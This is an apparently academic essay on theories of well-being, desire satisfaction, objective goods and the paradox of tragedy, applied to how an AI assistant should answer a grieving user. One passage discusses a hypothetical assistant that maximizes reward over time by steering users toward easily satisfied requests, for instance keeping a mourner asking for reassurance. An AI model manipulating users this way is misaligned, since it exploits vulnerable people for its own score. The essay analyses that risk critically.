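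Railton (2003), in *Facts and Values*, uses this idea to explain non-moral goodness, or what is good for a person. Roughly, something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you, considering your actual situation, would want you to want it.

Railton asks what a person's fully informed self would want the actual person to want, because the informed self's own desires may not suit that person. Imagine a labourer with little schooling whose fully informed counterpart has learned advanced mathematics and loves it. The counterpart might want to spend the evening on a theorem, but that would be useless advice for the labourer. As an adviser, the counterpart has to ask what the labourer should want given who he is. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Ernesto, who is trapped under a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He really doesn't want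 to, but he would want himself to do it if he could step back and think calmly.

The woman's adviser would know how she will sleep after each reply and how she'll remember this month in ten years. It might want her to talk about the Sunday calls, or it might equally want her to accept the reassurance and go to bed, because she has cried all week and her sister is coming tomorrow. So a developer can't assume that people's considered desires favour talking about grief over being reassured.

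Nobody can consult a fully informed version of themselves. A more practical test is whether people regret what they chose, but Parfit shows that this test can mislead. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, and having no regrets either way. If a lack of regret proved that an option was better, each evening would be better than the other. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, reading the play would be the better choice. The woman gets only one reply, so she has only one of the two reactions she would need to compare.

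### When people choose less happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people want things that they don't expect to make them happier. They put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults in a representative American telephone survey and 633 Cornell students. In one scenario, a job paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while another paid $140,000 but left time for only six. Some participants said both which job they thought they would choose and which would make them happier, or more satisfied with life, while others answered only one of these questions.

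On average, people who answered both picked the same option 83% of the time. Their two answers matched almost perfectly for a choice between an apple and an orange, which the researchers included as a check, but much less often for some decisions that students consider important.

| Choice | Same answer to both questions | Most common mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange (students) | 95% | 3% chose the orange but expected more happiness from the apple |
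| Sleep or income (Denver patients) | 87% | 12% chose income but expected more happiness from sleep |
| Sleep or income (students) | 75% | 23% chose income but expected more happiness from sleep |
| Selective or sociable college (students) | 75% | 22% chose the selective college but expected more happiness at the sociable one |
| Following an interest or a practical career (students) | 62% | 35% chose the career but expected more happiness from the interest |

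The students' percentages leave out anyone who expected to be equally happy either way.

The researchers also asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Of these, sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status best explained the choices that expected happiness didn't. Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor. It explained 38% of the variation in students' choices on its own, and adding all eleven other aspects raised that only to 41%. The other aspects mattered more in the choice between an interest and a career, where they raised the figure from 24% to 37%.

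When the researchers asked students about any such gaps in their answers, only 7% said they were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them. The gaps could still be errors, as some psychologists have interpreted similar results, but UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* suggests that researchers may instead be misreading what people want, since even well-informed people don't always put happiness first. In a small follow-up, students compared a world with women's expanded political and economic freedoms to one without them. More of them chose the freedoms while expecting to be less happy than did the reverse, which is difficult to see as a mistake.

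In all seven of the survey's scenarios that offered more money or income, people favoured that option more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Giving up happiness for a higher salary isn't much like giving it up to mourn, and none of the choices involved bereavement. The choices were also hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions may have made the gap look bigger. Where the researchers could compare, the average gap was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 when different people did.

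Some participants also said which option they would *want themselves* to choose, which is close to what Frankfurt and Railton had in mind. In 28% of cases, this differed from the option they thought they would actually choose. These participants had no extra information and little time to reflect, so their answers aren't fully considered desires. Still, a developer who knew only their choices would often have been wrong about what they wanted themselves to do.

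### Wanting what is bad for you

The most common objection to desire theory is that people want things that are bad for them. Heathwood's examples include a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river, not knowing it's polluted, and a patient who knows he needs a dentist but wants to avoid the drill. Many philosophers conclude that only informed or rational desires count toward well-being.

Heathwood thinks that concession is unnecessary. Quenching the man's thirst is good for him, considered by itself. If he died of something else a minute later, the drink would have made him better off. The drink is bad for him overall because the illness frustrates many of his other desires, such as his desire not to be in pain. A theory that counts only actual desires therefore gives the right answer, if it includes his later ones.

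If Heathwood is right, the reassuring reply could be a mistake even if the woman has no idealized self to consult, simply because it fulfilled one wish that night and frustrated stronger ones over the following months. Her rating that night can't reflect wishes she forms later.

Some desires seem bad even when they are fully informed. Parfit uses John Rawls's example of a man who could do important mathematics but, even with full information, prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. Parfit thinks such cases cast doubt on the Success Theory, and he doesn't accept the defence that real people never have such preferences. Heathwood replies that the grass counter's life lacks excellence but not well-being, and that we could harm him by making him stop. This reply assumes that well-being is separate from excellence, which defenders of objective lists deny.

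Heathwood also considers desires that come from marketing. Suppose late-night television makes someone want a vacuum haircutting device. If he no longer wants it when it arrives, getting it does him no good, because on Heathwood's view a desire has to last until its object arrives. But if he's delighted with it and stayed within his budget, Heathwood says he is better off, since a desire isn't defective just because of how it arose. This view sensibly guards against snobbery about other people's pleasures, but it also makes it easy for a company to count as benefiting people when it satisfies desires it created.

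### Comparing lives from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that Railton's appeal to an informed self is unworkable. To rank all the lives open to you, your informed self would have to know what each is like to live. But appreciating one life may require a character or a degree of innocence that would prevent you from appreciating another. Connie Rosati published a related criticism in 1995.

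Suppose the woman finds religious faith after her mother's death in one possible future and becomes a contented sceptic in another. Her adviser would have to share her faith to know from the inside what it does for her, and lack it to know what the sceptic's peace is like. If the adviser lived through the two futures in turn, it would experience the second as someone who remembered the first. If it forgot the first, it could no longer compare them. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, also doubts that Railton's analysis can achieve all its goals, especially for things that are good for someone in themselves.

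Even if nobody can be fully informed, a desire theorist can settle for smaller comparisons. The woman would be better informed if she learned that reassurance kept her awake last time, or that talking about her father after his death helped, and she doesn't need to assess every possible life to learn this.

Whether that's enough depends on what informed desires are supposed to do. A passage in *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's paper, distinguishes two views. On the first, a person's informed response indicates what is good for her, as a thermometer indicates temperature. On the second, her informed response is what makes something good for her. Sobel's objection is most damaging to the second view, because if no single informed response exists, nothing settles what is good for her. A developer who only needs evidence of what is good for users can still use informed responses,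 even if they are an imperfect guide.

### Desires that adapt to what is available

More information doesn't help much when circumstances have shaped the desire itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's work on how people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. A woman who has never been allowed to study may sincerely not want to. Even if she learned every fact about universities, she might still not want to, because she has had no chance to develop a taste for study.

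The same goes for the bereaved woman if months of nightly comfort have left her with no wish to talk about her mother. She might then reflect carefully and conclude that the assistant had been right, which is also what her ratings would indicate.

People sometimes change for good reasons, so their earlier desires shouldn't always take priority. Someone may practise an art until she can appreciate it, and a mourner who stops wanting to talk may be recovering. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider combining the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, but object that nobody knows how to weigh them. They also cite work showing how hard it is to separate legitimate from illegitimate influences on what people value.

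The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill that would replace a person's attachments with others that are easier to satisfy. Taking it would be better for her on a theory that only adds up satisfaction over a lifetime, but the essay suggests that it could be worse for her if she prefers to honour the attachments she has now. Some people would reply that she may be wrong about what's best for her. The essay grants that people often misjudge the desires they have or will have, but argues that changing her desires is different from correcting such a mistake. This gives the bereaved woman a reason to refuse such a pill, but not to refuse comfort, which can leave her attachment to her mother intact.

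### From human desires to an AI's objective

The same disagreement appears in writing about what AI systems should aim for. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on AI risk, describes meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them. Stock argued that the pills would be far more fun than real research, and Yudkowsky didn't dispute this.

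Yudkowsky argues that to reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only result of people's choices that matters, not just that it is the most important one or that nearly every choice leads to it. But a person can want a discovery both for the joy and for the discovery itself. Yudkowsky also says that full value seems to require both the real thing and someone's experience of it, so he wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screensaver in a locked room where no one sees them.

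Silverstein's objection to the experience machine also applies to Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill, since the refusal shows what he cares about and not what is good for him. But this objection matters less when deciding what an AI system should do. Someone who asks an assistant to help with her research wants the research done, and giving her the feeling of success instead would ignore her request, whatever the correct theory of well-being is. Yudkowsky also worries about agents powerful enough to change people's futures without them noticing. He thinks it matters whether people got where they are through their own efforts, even if they can't tell the difference.

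Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems shouldn't aim at satisfying preferences at all, including informed ones. They have no objection to reward models for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people can usually say how much comfort is worth how much time. Their concern is with assistants that help someone over years and in many areas of life. Suppose such an assistant tried to maximize its total reward over time:

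U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

Here s is the situation at each step and c is the context, such as what the user has asked for. The assistant could increase the total either by giving better help or by steering the user towards requests that are easier to satisfy. If reassurance reliably scored well and conversations about loss didn't, the assistant would have an incentive to keep a mourner asking for reassurance. Ordinary RLHF mostly trains for good replies within a given context, so this concern applies mainly to more ambitious systems.

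They propose training assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant, and note that developers already do something like this when asking raters to judge helpfulness or honesty. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. It recognizes that some options can't be ranked, and helps people make informed choices without trying to optimize their lives. It also understands that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests.

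That last standard needs careful handling because an assistant that overrides requests for the sake of a user's deeper values can easily become paternalistic, and it may be wrong about those values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively what the standards are, which leaves open who gets to speak for mourners. In this case, the assistant can simply ask the woman what she wants. She might answer that she needs to sleep now and would like to talk about her mother on Sunday, at the time she used to call.

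## The view that some things are good for people whatever they approve of

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, achievement and love, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. They can therefore say that the woman who never got to study, and now has no wish to, is missing knowledge, whereas desire theorists have trouble explaining what she is missing.

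The bereaved woman could be in a similar position. If facing her mother's death honestly is good for her in itself, the reassuring reply may have left her worse off in one way, even if she liked it, slept well all week and never wished for a different conversation.

### What goes on the list

Parfit's examples of good things include moral goodness, rational activity, knowledge, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include betrayal, deception, the loss of liberty or dignity, and sadistic pleasure. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, names loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

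The lists overlap a lot, but their differences matter in some cases, such as that of the widow who would rather not read her husband's old letters. If knowledge is good for people in itself, she would gain something by reading them, though perhaps not enough to make up for the distress. Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list. He suggests that when knowledge seems good for someone, the benefit is that she has achieved an intellectual goal or exercised an intellectual virtue, so listing knowledge as well would count the same benefit twice. The widow has no such goal, so on his list she may lose very little by leaving the letters unread.

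To test a list of goods, Fletcher imagines two people whose lives contain the same goods, then gives one of them something extra, such as a friendship. If that person now seems better off, friendship probably belongs on the list. He admits that these judgements can go wrong, for instance because we are thinking about how useful a friend would be. He hasn't run the test for aesthetic appreciation. He also calls his list only half a theory because it leaves out what is bad for people, which we would also need to consider when assessing grief or a harrowing play.

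### Explaining the list

A list of what is good for people doesn't explain why those things are good for them. Fletcher contrasts the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, with the divine command theory, on which an act is wrong because God forbids it. Desire theorists give an explanation but no list, since they think that whatever is good for you is good because you want it. Hedonists do give a list, but pleasure is the only item on it.

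Hedonists also disregard people's attitudes when judging what is good for them. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If he feels pleasure anyway, a hedonist has to say it was good for him, however much he wishes it hadn't happened.

People can also agree that something is bad for a person and disagree about why. In Parfit's example, desire theorists think being deceived is bad for you because you don't want it, while list theorists think you don't want it because it's bad for you. The disagreement matters in practice when someone no longer minds being deceived. Suppose the woman sincerely says she'd prefer a kind lie about how her mother died. A list theorist can still count the lie as a loss to her, though perhaps a small one compared with a night's sleep.

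Some perfectionists list the things that are good for people and also explain why they are good. Thomas Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, uses the term broadly for theories that list objective goods such as knowledge, virtue and the achievement of difficult goals, and narrowly for theories that ground these goods in human nature. On the narrow version, which has its roots in Aristotle, knowledge is good for us because it develops our capacity to reason, which is fundamental to being human.

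Perfectionism replaces a seemingly arbitrary list of goods with a single idea. But people are also unusually good at deceiving and humiliating one another, and no one would want to list those abilities as good for them. A perfectionist has to say which capacities count, and it's hard to do that without relying on the list the theory was meant to justify. Fletcher thinks list theorists don't need a deeper explanation. Every explanation stops somewhere, and hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for people either.

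### Pain as a means to something good

If any of these theories is right, a negative experience could matter because it leads to or is part of something on the list, or because it is the right response to something bad.

In *Precis of Suffering and Virtue*, a summary of his book, Michael Brady (2021) argues that people need to suffer to develop virtues such as courage, humility and compassion. He also thinks suffering is essential to wisdom, because it fixes our attention on a bad situation and makes us look for reasons to believe or doubt that things are as they feel. He adds that suffering for someone can show them that they are loved, which may strengthen the relationship.

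Suffering is still bad insofar as it is only a means to something good. Suppose a month of misery counts as −3 for someone and the patience she learns from it counts as +5, for a net gain of 2. If she could have become just as patient by looking after a garden she enjoyed, she would have gained at least 5, so she would have had good reason to prefer the garden. Hedonists explain many valued pains in the same way, except that for them the later benefit has to be pleasure.

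Whether suffering has these effects is partly an empirical question, as is whether students learn more when they struggle. Many people are bitter after a bad year. Brady considers suffering necessary for these virtues but not sufficient, and he agrees that much suffering has no value and that we should relieve it. Reviewing his book in *Suffering and Virtue*, Stonestreet (2019) would have liked a fuller account of which suffering to accept and which to prevent. Brady has since conceded that his claims were probably too general, and nobody could use them as they stand to decide which reply the woman should get.

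Stonestreet also wonders whether a world in which nobody needed compassion would be better than ours. She suspects that it might be, but that its inhabitants wouldn't be recognizably human. Her answer helps Brady only if his claim is limited to creatures like us, as he says it is.

### Difficulty as part of an achievement

Climbing Everest is an achievement, but reaching the top by helicopter isn't. Bradford (2016) uses this example in *Featured Philosop-her*, where she summarizes her book *Achievement* (2015). In her view, an achievement is a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in some product. Tying your shoelaces isn't normally an achievement, but it is for a man with one arm. The competence requirement excludes people who are hopelessly confused about what they're doing, though she allows for luck, as in the development of penicillin.

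An achievement's product needn't be worth anything, since there is nothing valuable in itself about being on top of a mountain. *The Value of Achievements* (Bradford, 2012) argues that even when the product is valuable, as a cure for cancer is, its value can't account for the achievement's overall value. On Bradford's perfectionist account, exercising characteristic human capacities is good for us, and she thinks philosophers have overlooked one of these capacities, the will. Difficult activities exercise the will, so difficulty is part of what makes an achievement valuable. A student who has an AI system write her proof gets the product, much as someone who takes a helicopter to a summit gets the view, but she misses the difficult work that Bradford values.

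But an activity can be difficult without being unpleasant. A climber may strain hard and love it. If effort is what matters, her climb is worth as much as that of someone who worked equally hard and hated it, so the second climber's misery adds no value. Bradford's argument therefore gives us a reason to accept unpleasant strain when the effort requires it, but doesn't show that the unpleasantness is good in itself.

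Bradford points out that people often choose to do things the hard way, such as baking bread and brewing beer when they could easily buy better. Since we pursue hobbies for their own sake, she takes them as evidence of what we think is worth doing. Even if difficulty is good, it doesn't follow that we should all wash our clothes with a washboard, partly because there are more valuable achievements to spend the time on.

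Other perfectionists think that she gives effort too much weight. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that her account focuses too narrowly on the will, and that an achievement can express any of a range of human capacities. A poet whose best lines come easily has surely achieved something. Hurka proposed judging achievements by their generality, in lectures described in Joseph Moore's *Event Summary* (2024). An achievement is more general if its goal involves more people, places and times, or if someone reaches it by bringing together many smaller goals. A well-planned dinner for forty might then be a greater achievement than a long day at the washboard, even if the laundry took more willpower. If Hurka is right, a clearer textbook that spared a student some of her struggle would take away nothing valuable, as long as she still brought together as much of the material.

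Bradford's account also suggests that a failure can be as valuable as a success, since it may involve as much effort and competence. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, she has more recently argued that failures can also be bad in themselves.

### Pain as the right response

Suppose the woman really did neglect her mother, and feels remorse. Brady would say that remorse can be part of being virtuous. It makes her notice what she needs to notice and moves her to act, perhaps by calling an aunt she has also been neglecting. He thinks feelings like this do so better than any feasible alternative. A calm belief that she behaved badly might never lead her to call. Remorse also fits what she did, much as some philosophers think grief fits a death.

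But remorse hurts, and it's odd to call something painful good in itself. According to Stonestreet, Brady answers that a bad feeling can fit the wrong it responds to, and that this fit is good in itself. The feeling is bad, but the whole made up of the feeling and the wrong can still be good.

Suppose the daughter's remorse counts as −3 because it is painful and +5 because it fits what she did. The total is 2, the same as for the month of misery that taught the gardener patience. The two cases differ when the pain can be avoided. The gardener can skip the misery and keep the patience. If the daughter takes a pill that removes the painful feeling, the remorse goes too, and with it both values, so her total drops from 2 to 0.

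A stronger view is that the pain itself becomes good in this setting. Brady comes close to this when he writes that forms of suffering can be intrinsically good when directed at something bad. The difference would matter if the woman could choose how strongly to feel. If the pain is good, dulling it would be a loss. If it is only a bad part of a good whole, she should want as little of it as real remorse allows, though that could still be a lot if serious wrongs warrant strong remorse.

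Brady counts a sensation as unpleasant if the person wants it to stop, but he says she suffers only if she also wants the whole unpleasant experience to stop. So if the woman is content to sit and cry about her mother, she isn't suffering in his sense, however unpleasant the crying is. His argument is about people who want relief, who are presumably the users most likely to approve of a reply that provides it.

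### The case that pain is always bad for the person in it

Someone can accept much of this and still insist that pain is always bad for whoever feels it. Parfit mentions drugs that stop people from disliking their sensations, even though people say the sensations themselves haven't changed. We would call such drugs effective painkillers, which suggests to him that a pain is bad because the person dislikes it. On that view, every pain is bad for the person who feels it, since a sensation she didn't dislike wouldn't be a pain in the sense that matters. Remorse could still be worth having overall, but its painfulness would always count against it.

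Fletcher's method of comparing two people can be used to support the same side. Suppose two daughters loved their mothers equally, understand their mothers' deaths equally well and treat everyone around them equally well afterwards, but one of them hurts less. It's natural to think that the one who hurts less is better off. If she is, the extra pain was bad for the other daughter.

A defender of fitting pain will object that nobody could be like this. A daughter who hardly hurt wouldn't be responding to the death in the same way, so the two cases differ in more than pain. The matter would be easier to settle if we knew how much of remorse or grief could remain without the painful feeling, but we can't learn that from philosophers' examples. An opponent of fitting pain might instead grant that the pain makes her a better daughter but deny that it makes her better off. Anyone who, like Fletcher,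 counts virtue as part of well-being can't give that reply.

Even if some pain is valuable, telling people so can be cruel. Brady agrees with the writer Barbara Ehrenreich that some kinds of positivity about suffering put an extra burden on those who suffer, and thinks any encouragement should begin by acknowledging how bad things are. Ehrenreich's complaint would fairly apply to an assistant that told the woman her loss was building character.

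### Goods that leave a person cold

Many objective-list theorists seem committed to saying that a man's life is going well if he has a distinguished career, wide learning and a devoted family, even if he feels nothing about any of it. Railton, in a passage that Fletcher quotes, called it "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to imagine that what is good for a person might fail to engage him.

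Fletcher replies that everything on his list already involves some favourable attitude. Nobody can have a friend without feeling affection, or achieve something without aiming at it, so the man who feels nothing has fewer of the listed goods than he appears to. Fletcher also avoids a problem that desire theorists face. He doesn't think wanting something is enough to make it good for you, so he needn't say that Parfit's life goes better when a stranger he once met recovers from an illness, as Parfit hoped.

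The reply works better for friendship than for achievement. The only attitude Fletcher says achievement requires is aiming, and a burnt-out surgeon can aim to save a patient, succeed, and feel nothing. The reply also doesn't address goods that other theorists list but Fletcher doesn't, such as knowledge of an unwelcome truth.

Hybrid theorists meet the objection by requiring both a real good and the person's endorsement of it. Parfit sketches such a view at the end of his appendix. He describes hedonists who ask whether knowledge would be good for someone who got no enjoyment from it and had no desire for it to continue. They answer no, and conclude that the enjoyment was the only valuable part. But that follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Perhaps knowledge without enjoyment is worth little or nothing, enjoyment of worthless things is worth little or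 nothing, and the two together are worth a lot. Parfit gives no formula, but multiplication captures the idea:

value for her = (worth of the thing) × (strength of her attitude towards it)

If either factor is zero, so is the product.

Whether a hybrid theory can count grieving as good for someone depends largely on which attitude it requires. Parfit sometimes writes of pleasure and sometimes of strongly wanting to be engaged in the activity. If the theory requires pleasure, a mourner's tears can hardly qualify. But she may strongly want to spend the evening remembering her mother even though she finds it painful, and a hybrid theorist who requires only wanting can count that evening as good for her.

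Hybrid theorists must also decide when the endorsement has to come. A boy who hates his violin lessons at ten may be very glad of them at thirty. Hybrid theorists disagree with pure list theorists about whether the lessons benefited him at ten only if his later gladness doesn't count as endorsement. A thumbs-up isn't the endorsement they require either, since the woman might approve of a reply because it is kind and well written without much wanting the conversation it invites.

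### Whose list, and how to weigh it

Parfit's list of possible bad things includes "aesthetic pleasure in what is in fact ugly", which may reflect a professor's taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* quotes John Rawls's description of perfectionism, which mentions excellence in art, science and culture, a standard that professional philosophers meet fairly well.

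Bradford answers that achievement is much more common than we tend to think, and that subsistence farmers, stay-at-home parents and keen amateur carpenters all lead lives of achievement. Hurka adds up value across everybody, so many modest achievements could outweigh a few grand ones. He wants governments to support the arts and education through subsidies rather than coercion. Fletcher points out that a list of what is good for you doesn't give anyone permission to force it on you. A company could be right that honest mourning is good for people and still have no right to press it on a woman who asked for comfort.

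These replies deal with snobbery about who can live well, and with bullying, but they don't show that the lists are correct. Rice defends his list by appealing to people's considered judgements. If philosophers mostly hear the judgements of people who have been to university, the lists may leave out things that others value.

Even with a correct list, we wouldn't know how to weigh its items. Fletcher leaves open whether all six goods count equally and whether a good life needs some minimum of each. Suppose the harder conversation takes away 3 units of the woman's pleasure and gives her 2 units of whatever is good about facing her loss. It is better for her only if a unit of that good is worth more than 1.5 units of pleasure, and the list doesn't give that number. A desire theorist could at least look at how strongly she wants each thing. Hurka's idea of generality helps compare one piece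 of knowledge with another, but not knowledge with a good night's sleep. People make such trade-offs all the time without using numbers, but a developer who trained an assistant to promote several goods at once would have to choose the weights or let the training data determine them.

### A psychologically rich life

Philosophers' lists of what is good for people seldom include an interesting life. *The psychologically rich life* (2020), by the philosopher Lorraine Besser and the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi, proposes a complex life, in which a person has a variety of interesting experiences and deep emotions, either firsthand or vicariously, and contrasts it with a monotonous one. Vicarious experience would include novels and tragedies. *A psychologically rich life* (2021), by Oishi and Erin Westgate, also emphasizes experiences that change a person's perspective. According to the University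 of Florida's *Psychologists introduce third path to a ‘good life’*, their research indicates that some people prioritize novelty and intellectual stimulation even when the experience is difficult or unpleasant.

This allows negative experiences to be good for people without making unpleasantness itself good. A frightening journey can be good for someone because it was interesting or changed how they see things, and a delightful journey that did the same would be good for them too. Besser (2023) argues that the interesting is a value distinct from the pleasant, so hedonists are wrong to judge experiences only by how pleasant or painful they are.

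Oishi and colleagues asked people in the United States, Germany, Norway, Portugal, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and Angola about their ideal lives. Young (2021) reports in *We've neglected the role of "psychological richness"* that when participants could pick from a list of features, they chose some from happy, meaningful and psychologically rich lives. The researchers then made them choose just one kind of life. Scientific American gives the ranges for happy and meaningful lives, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Psychologically Rich Life* gives the range for rich ones.

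| Life chosen | Lowest share in any country | Highest share in any country |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 49.7% | 69.9% |
| Meaningful | 14.2% | 38.5% |
| Psychologically rich | 6.7% | 16.8% |

The share of people who chose a rich life was lowest in Singapore and highest in Germany, where fewer than one in five chose it. A forced choice shows only what people put first, and many who chose happiness presumably want an interesting life too. Still, the figures give developers no reason to assume that most users would trade happiness for a rich life. They do suggest that a minority would, and training on pooled ratings can almost erase a minority's preference.

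There is some evidence that richness is separate from happiness. Young reports that students who studied abroad ended up with higher richness scores than those who stayed on campus, though the two groups had started out alike, while their happiness and meaning scores didn't change. But students who go abroad may differ from the others in ways the starting scores didn't measure.

In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) looked for the feelings that go with each kind of life. They asked 158 students at the University of Virginia, and then 435 American adults, how often they had felt each of 100 emotions in the past month. Grief was the only emotion that stood out in both studies as a sign of a psychologically rich life. Other unpleasant feelings were signs of a less psychologically rich life, including dejection among the students and unhappiness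 and embarrassment among the adults.

The link with grief is fragile. In the larger study, the main statistical model gave grief a weight of zero. Oishi and Cha kept it because it appeared in roughly four out of five reruns on resampled data and because a separate Bayesian analysis strongly favoured including it. A correlation also can't show that grief made anyone's life richer. People who are close to many others have more people to lose, and those relationships alone might make their lives rich.

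## Why people choose sad music, tragedy and other unpleasant feelings

People choose sad songs and tragedies even though they wouldn't choose to suffer the losses these depict. Their reasons bear on the dispute between hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists about well-being. Someone who plays a lament may want the sadness itself. She may instead want a pleasure that comes with it, which is how hedonists usually explain why people value pain. Or she may want something else, such as a better understanding of what she has lived through, which an objective-list theorist could count as good for her even if she didn't enjoy gaining it. Desire theorists can accept any of these explanations, provided that she would still want the thing on reflection.

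People's motives don't determine what is good for them, but if everyone who sought out sadness were ultimately seeking pleasure, critics of hedonism would lose some of their best examples.

### Hume's puzzle

In his 1757 essay *Of Tragedy*, the philosopher David Hume wondered why audiences enjoy plays that fill them with sorrow, terror and anxiety. He was most struck that their pleasure seems to grow with their distress: "The more they are touched and affected, the more are they delighted".

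Pain and pleasure often come together without puzzling anyone. Children who play in the snow get cold fingers, but they would happily keep the fun and lose the cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Tragedy* (2025) uses this example to show why tragedy is different. In 1681 Nahum Tate rewrote *King Lear* so that Lear and Cordelia survive, and it would be odd to recommend his version because it is less upsetting. The encyclopedia states the puzzle as three claims that seem plausible separately but can't all be true:

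1. Appreciating a tragedy properly involves an unpleasant state of mind.
2. People don't take pleasure in unpleasant states of mind.
3. People take pleasure in appreciating a tragedy properly.

A hedonist will want to keep the third claim and look for the pleasure in tragedy. Someone who thinks tragedy has value apart from pleasure can give up that claim and accept that watching *King Lear* is miserable.

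### Looking for the pleasure

Hume thought that art could convert distress into pleasure. His example was the Roman orator Cicero, who described terrible events so eloquently that his listeners' horror added to their delight. An objection in the encyclopedia is that Cicero's listeners responded only once, to the events as he described them. If that response was pleasant, there was no earlier distress to convert, and his eloquence produced a different emotion from the one a plain account would have.

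The psychologist Paul Rozin offers an explanation he calls benign masochism. A person's body reacts to something as a threat, she realizes that there is no danger, and she enjoys being in control of her body. This fits roller coasters and very hot chillies well but fits bereavement badly, because a mourner's distress is a response to a real loss.

Other hedonists say that audiences put up with the distress in exchange for beautiful language and fine acting. That would be no more puzzling than putting up with the dentist to have healthy teeth. But it doesn't explain why people often choose a tragedy when comedies can offer both too. The explanation works only if the distress provides some pleasure that a cheerful play can't.

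One possible explanation, suggested by the American philosopher Susan Feagin, is that people take pleasure in finding that villainy and injustice upset them. Rousseau had already been scathing about this sort of satisfaction, which he thought let theatregoers admire their own humanity without helping anyone. Many unkind people also cry at plays, so the tears may not be good evidence of virtue.

Evers and Deng (2015), in *Acknowledgement and the paradox of tragedy*, suggest a pleasure that is less about oneself. They think people like it when a work acknowledges something sad about life by presenting it as both sad and important. Their first example is Robert Herrick's poem advising readers to gather rosebuds while they can, because they will soon be old. Readers enjoy the poem's sound, but they also appreciate its acknowledgement that youth ends. Evers and Deng tentatively suggest that this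 pleasure comes from sharing the view of the world that the work expresses. A reader doesn't have to think about this consciously, just as someone can be irritated by a racist remark without first reminding herself that she opposes racism.

One objection is that funerals acknowledge a death, yet hardly anyone enjoys them. Evers and Deng reply that acute grief can leave no room for the pleasure, though people still value the acknowledgement. The woman whose mother died three weeks ago, for example, might value a message that treats her loss as important but get no pleasure from it. Acknowledgement would then be something she wants for its own sake, or that is good for her in itself, and a hedonist would need to point to some other pleasure to explain its value.

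### Safety and control

A theatregoer knows that nobody on stage is really dying, and she can walk out. Some philosophers think this control makes the distress bearable or even changes its character. The encyclopedia mentions the objection that someone can know she is free to leave the cinema and still find the film horrible.

Explanations based on psychological distance have a similar problem. A story seems to move people most when they are absorbed in it and have stopped thinking about themselves, but distance seems to require remembering that it's only a story. Perhaps people's attention moves back and forth between the story and the awareness that it's only a story. Distance also doesn't depend on fiction, since people read gripping histories of real battles.

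Neither control nor distance explains why anyone would want the distress. Winfried Menninghaus and colleagues therefore combined distance with a second group of processes in their Distancing-Embracing model (2017). In this model, knowing that something is art keeps the negative emotion from taking over. The audience can then embrace the emotion, which holds their attention, mixes with pleasant feelings and helps them find meaning in the work. The model is still meant to explain enjoyment, so a hedonist can accept all of it.

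### Value without enjoyment

The philosopher Aaron Smuts, who surveyed the main explanations for the appeal of painful art in *Art and Negative Affect* (2009), rejected the assumption that people enjoy it. He pointed out that they often describe it as gut-wrenching and devastating rather than pleasant on balance. A hedonist might reply that the feelings are perhaps less painful than these descriptions suggest, because pity for Cordelia in *King Lear* has usually faded by the next morning, while pity for a real victim stays with people and makes them want to help.

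Smuts thought that people want rich experiences, which engage their minds, senses and emotions all at once. In ordinary life, many such experiences would involve serious harm or loss. A person watching Lear carry Cordelia's body can learn something of what it is like to lose a daughter without losing one. On this view, the experience as a whole is valuable, though the pain by itself is not. The idea is close to Oishi and Besser's concept of a psychologically rich life.

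Other philosophers say that tragedy teaches people about suffering or about how much they could lose. This doesn't easily explain why people see *King Lear* again once they know the lesson, although they may understand it better the second time. People may also want only to feel that they have learned something, whether or not they have. Nozick's experience machine raises the same question. If the feeling of insight is enough, the explanation is hedonistic after all. The encyclopedia has a good reply: people like artificial sweeteners only because they are built to like sugar. Likewise, people may enjoy a false sense of insight only because they generally care about real insight.

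There may be no single answer, and *Art and painful emotion*, an update of Smuts's survey, recommends accepting several explanations. The philosopher Iskra Fileva lists several reasons for embracing painful experiences, including that they are meaningful, bring some benefit, or fit a person's idea of who she is. The last reason is also important in depression.

### What listeners to sad music report

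Philosophers mostly rely on their own experience of watching tragedy. In *The Paradox of Music-Evoked Sadness*, Taruffi and Koelsch (2014) asked 772 people about listening to sad music. They recruited participants through student mailing lists and a research newsletter, and about two thirds called themselves music lovers. The average age was 28. Just over half had grown up in Europe, and most of the others in Asia or North America.

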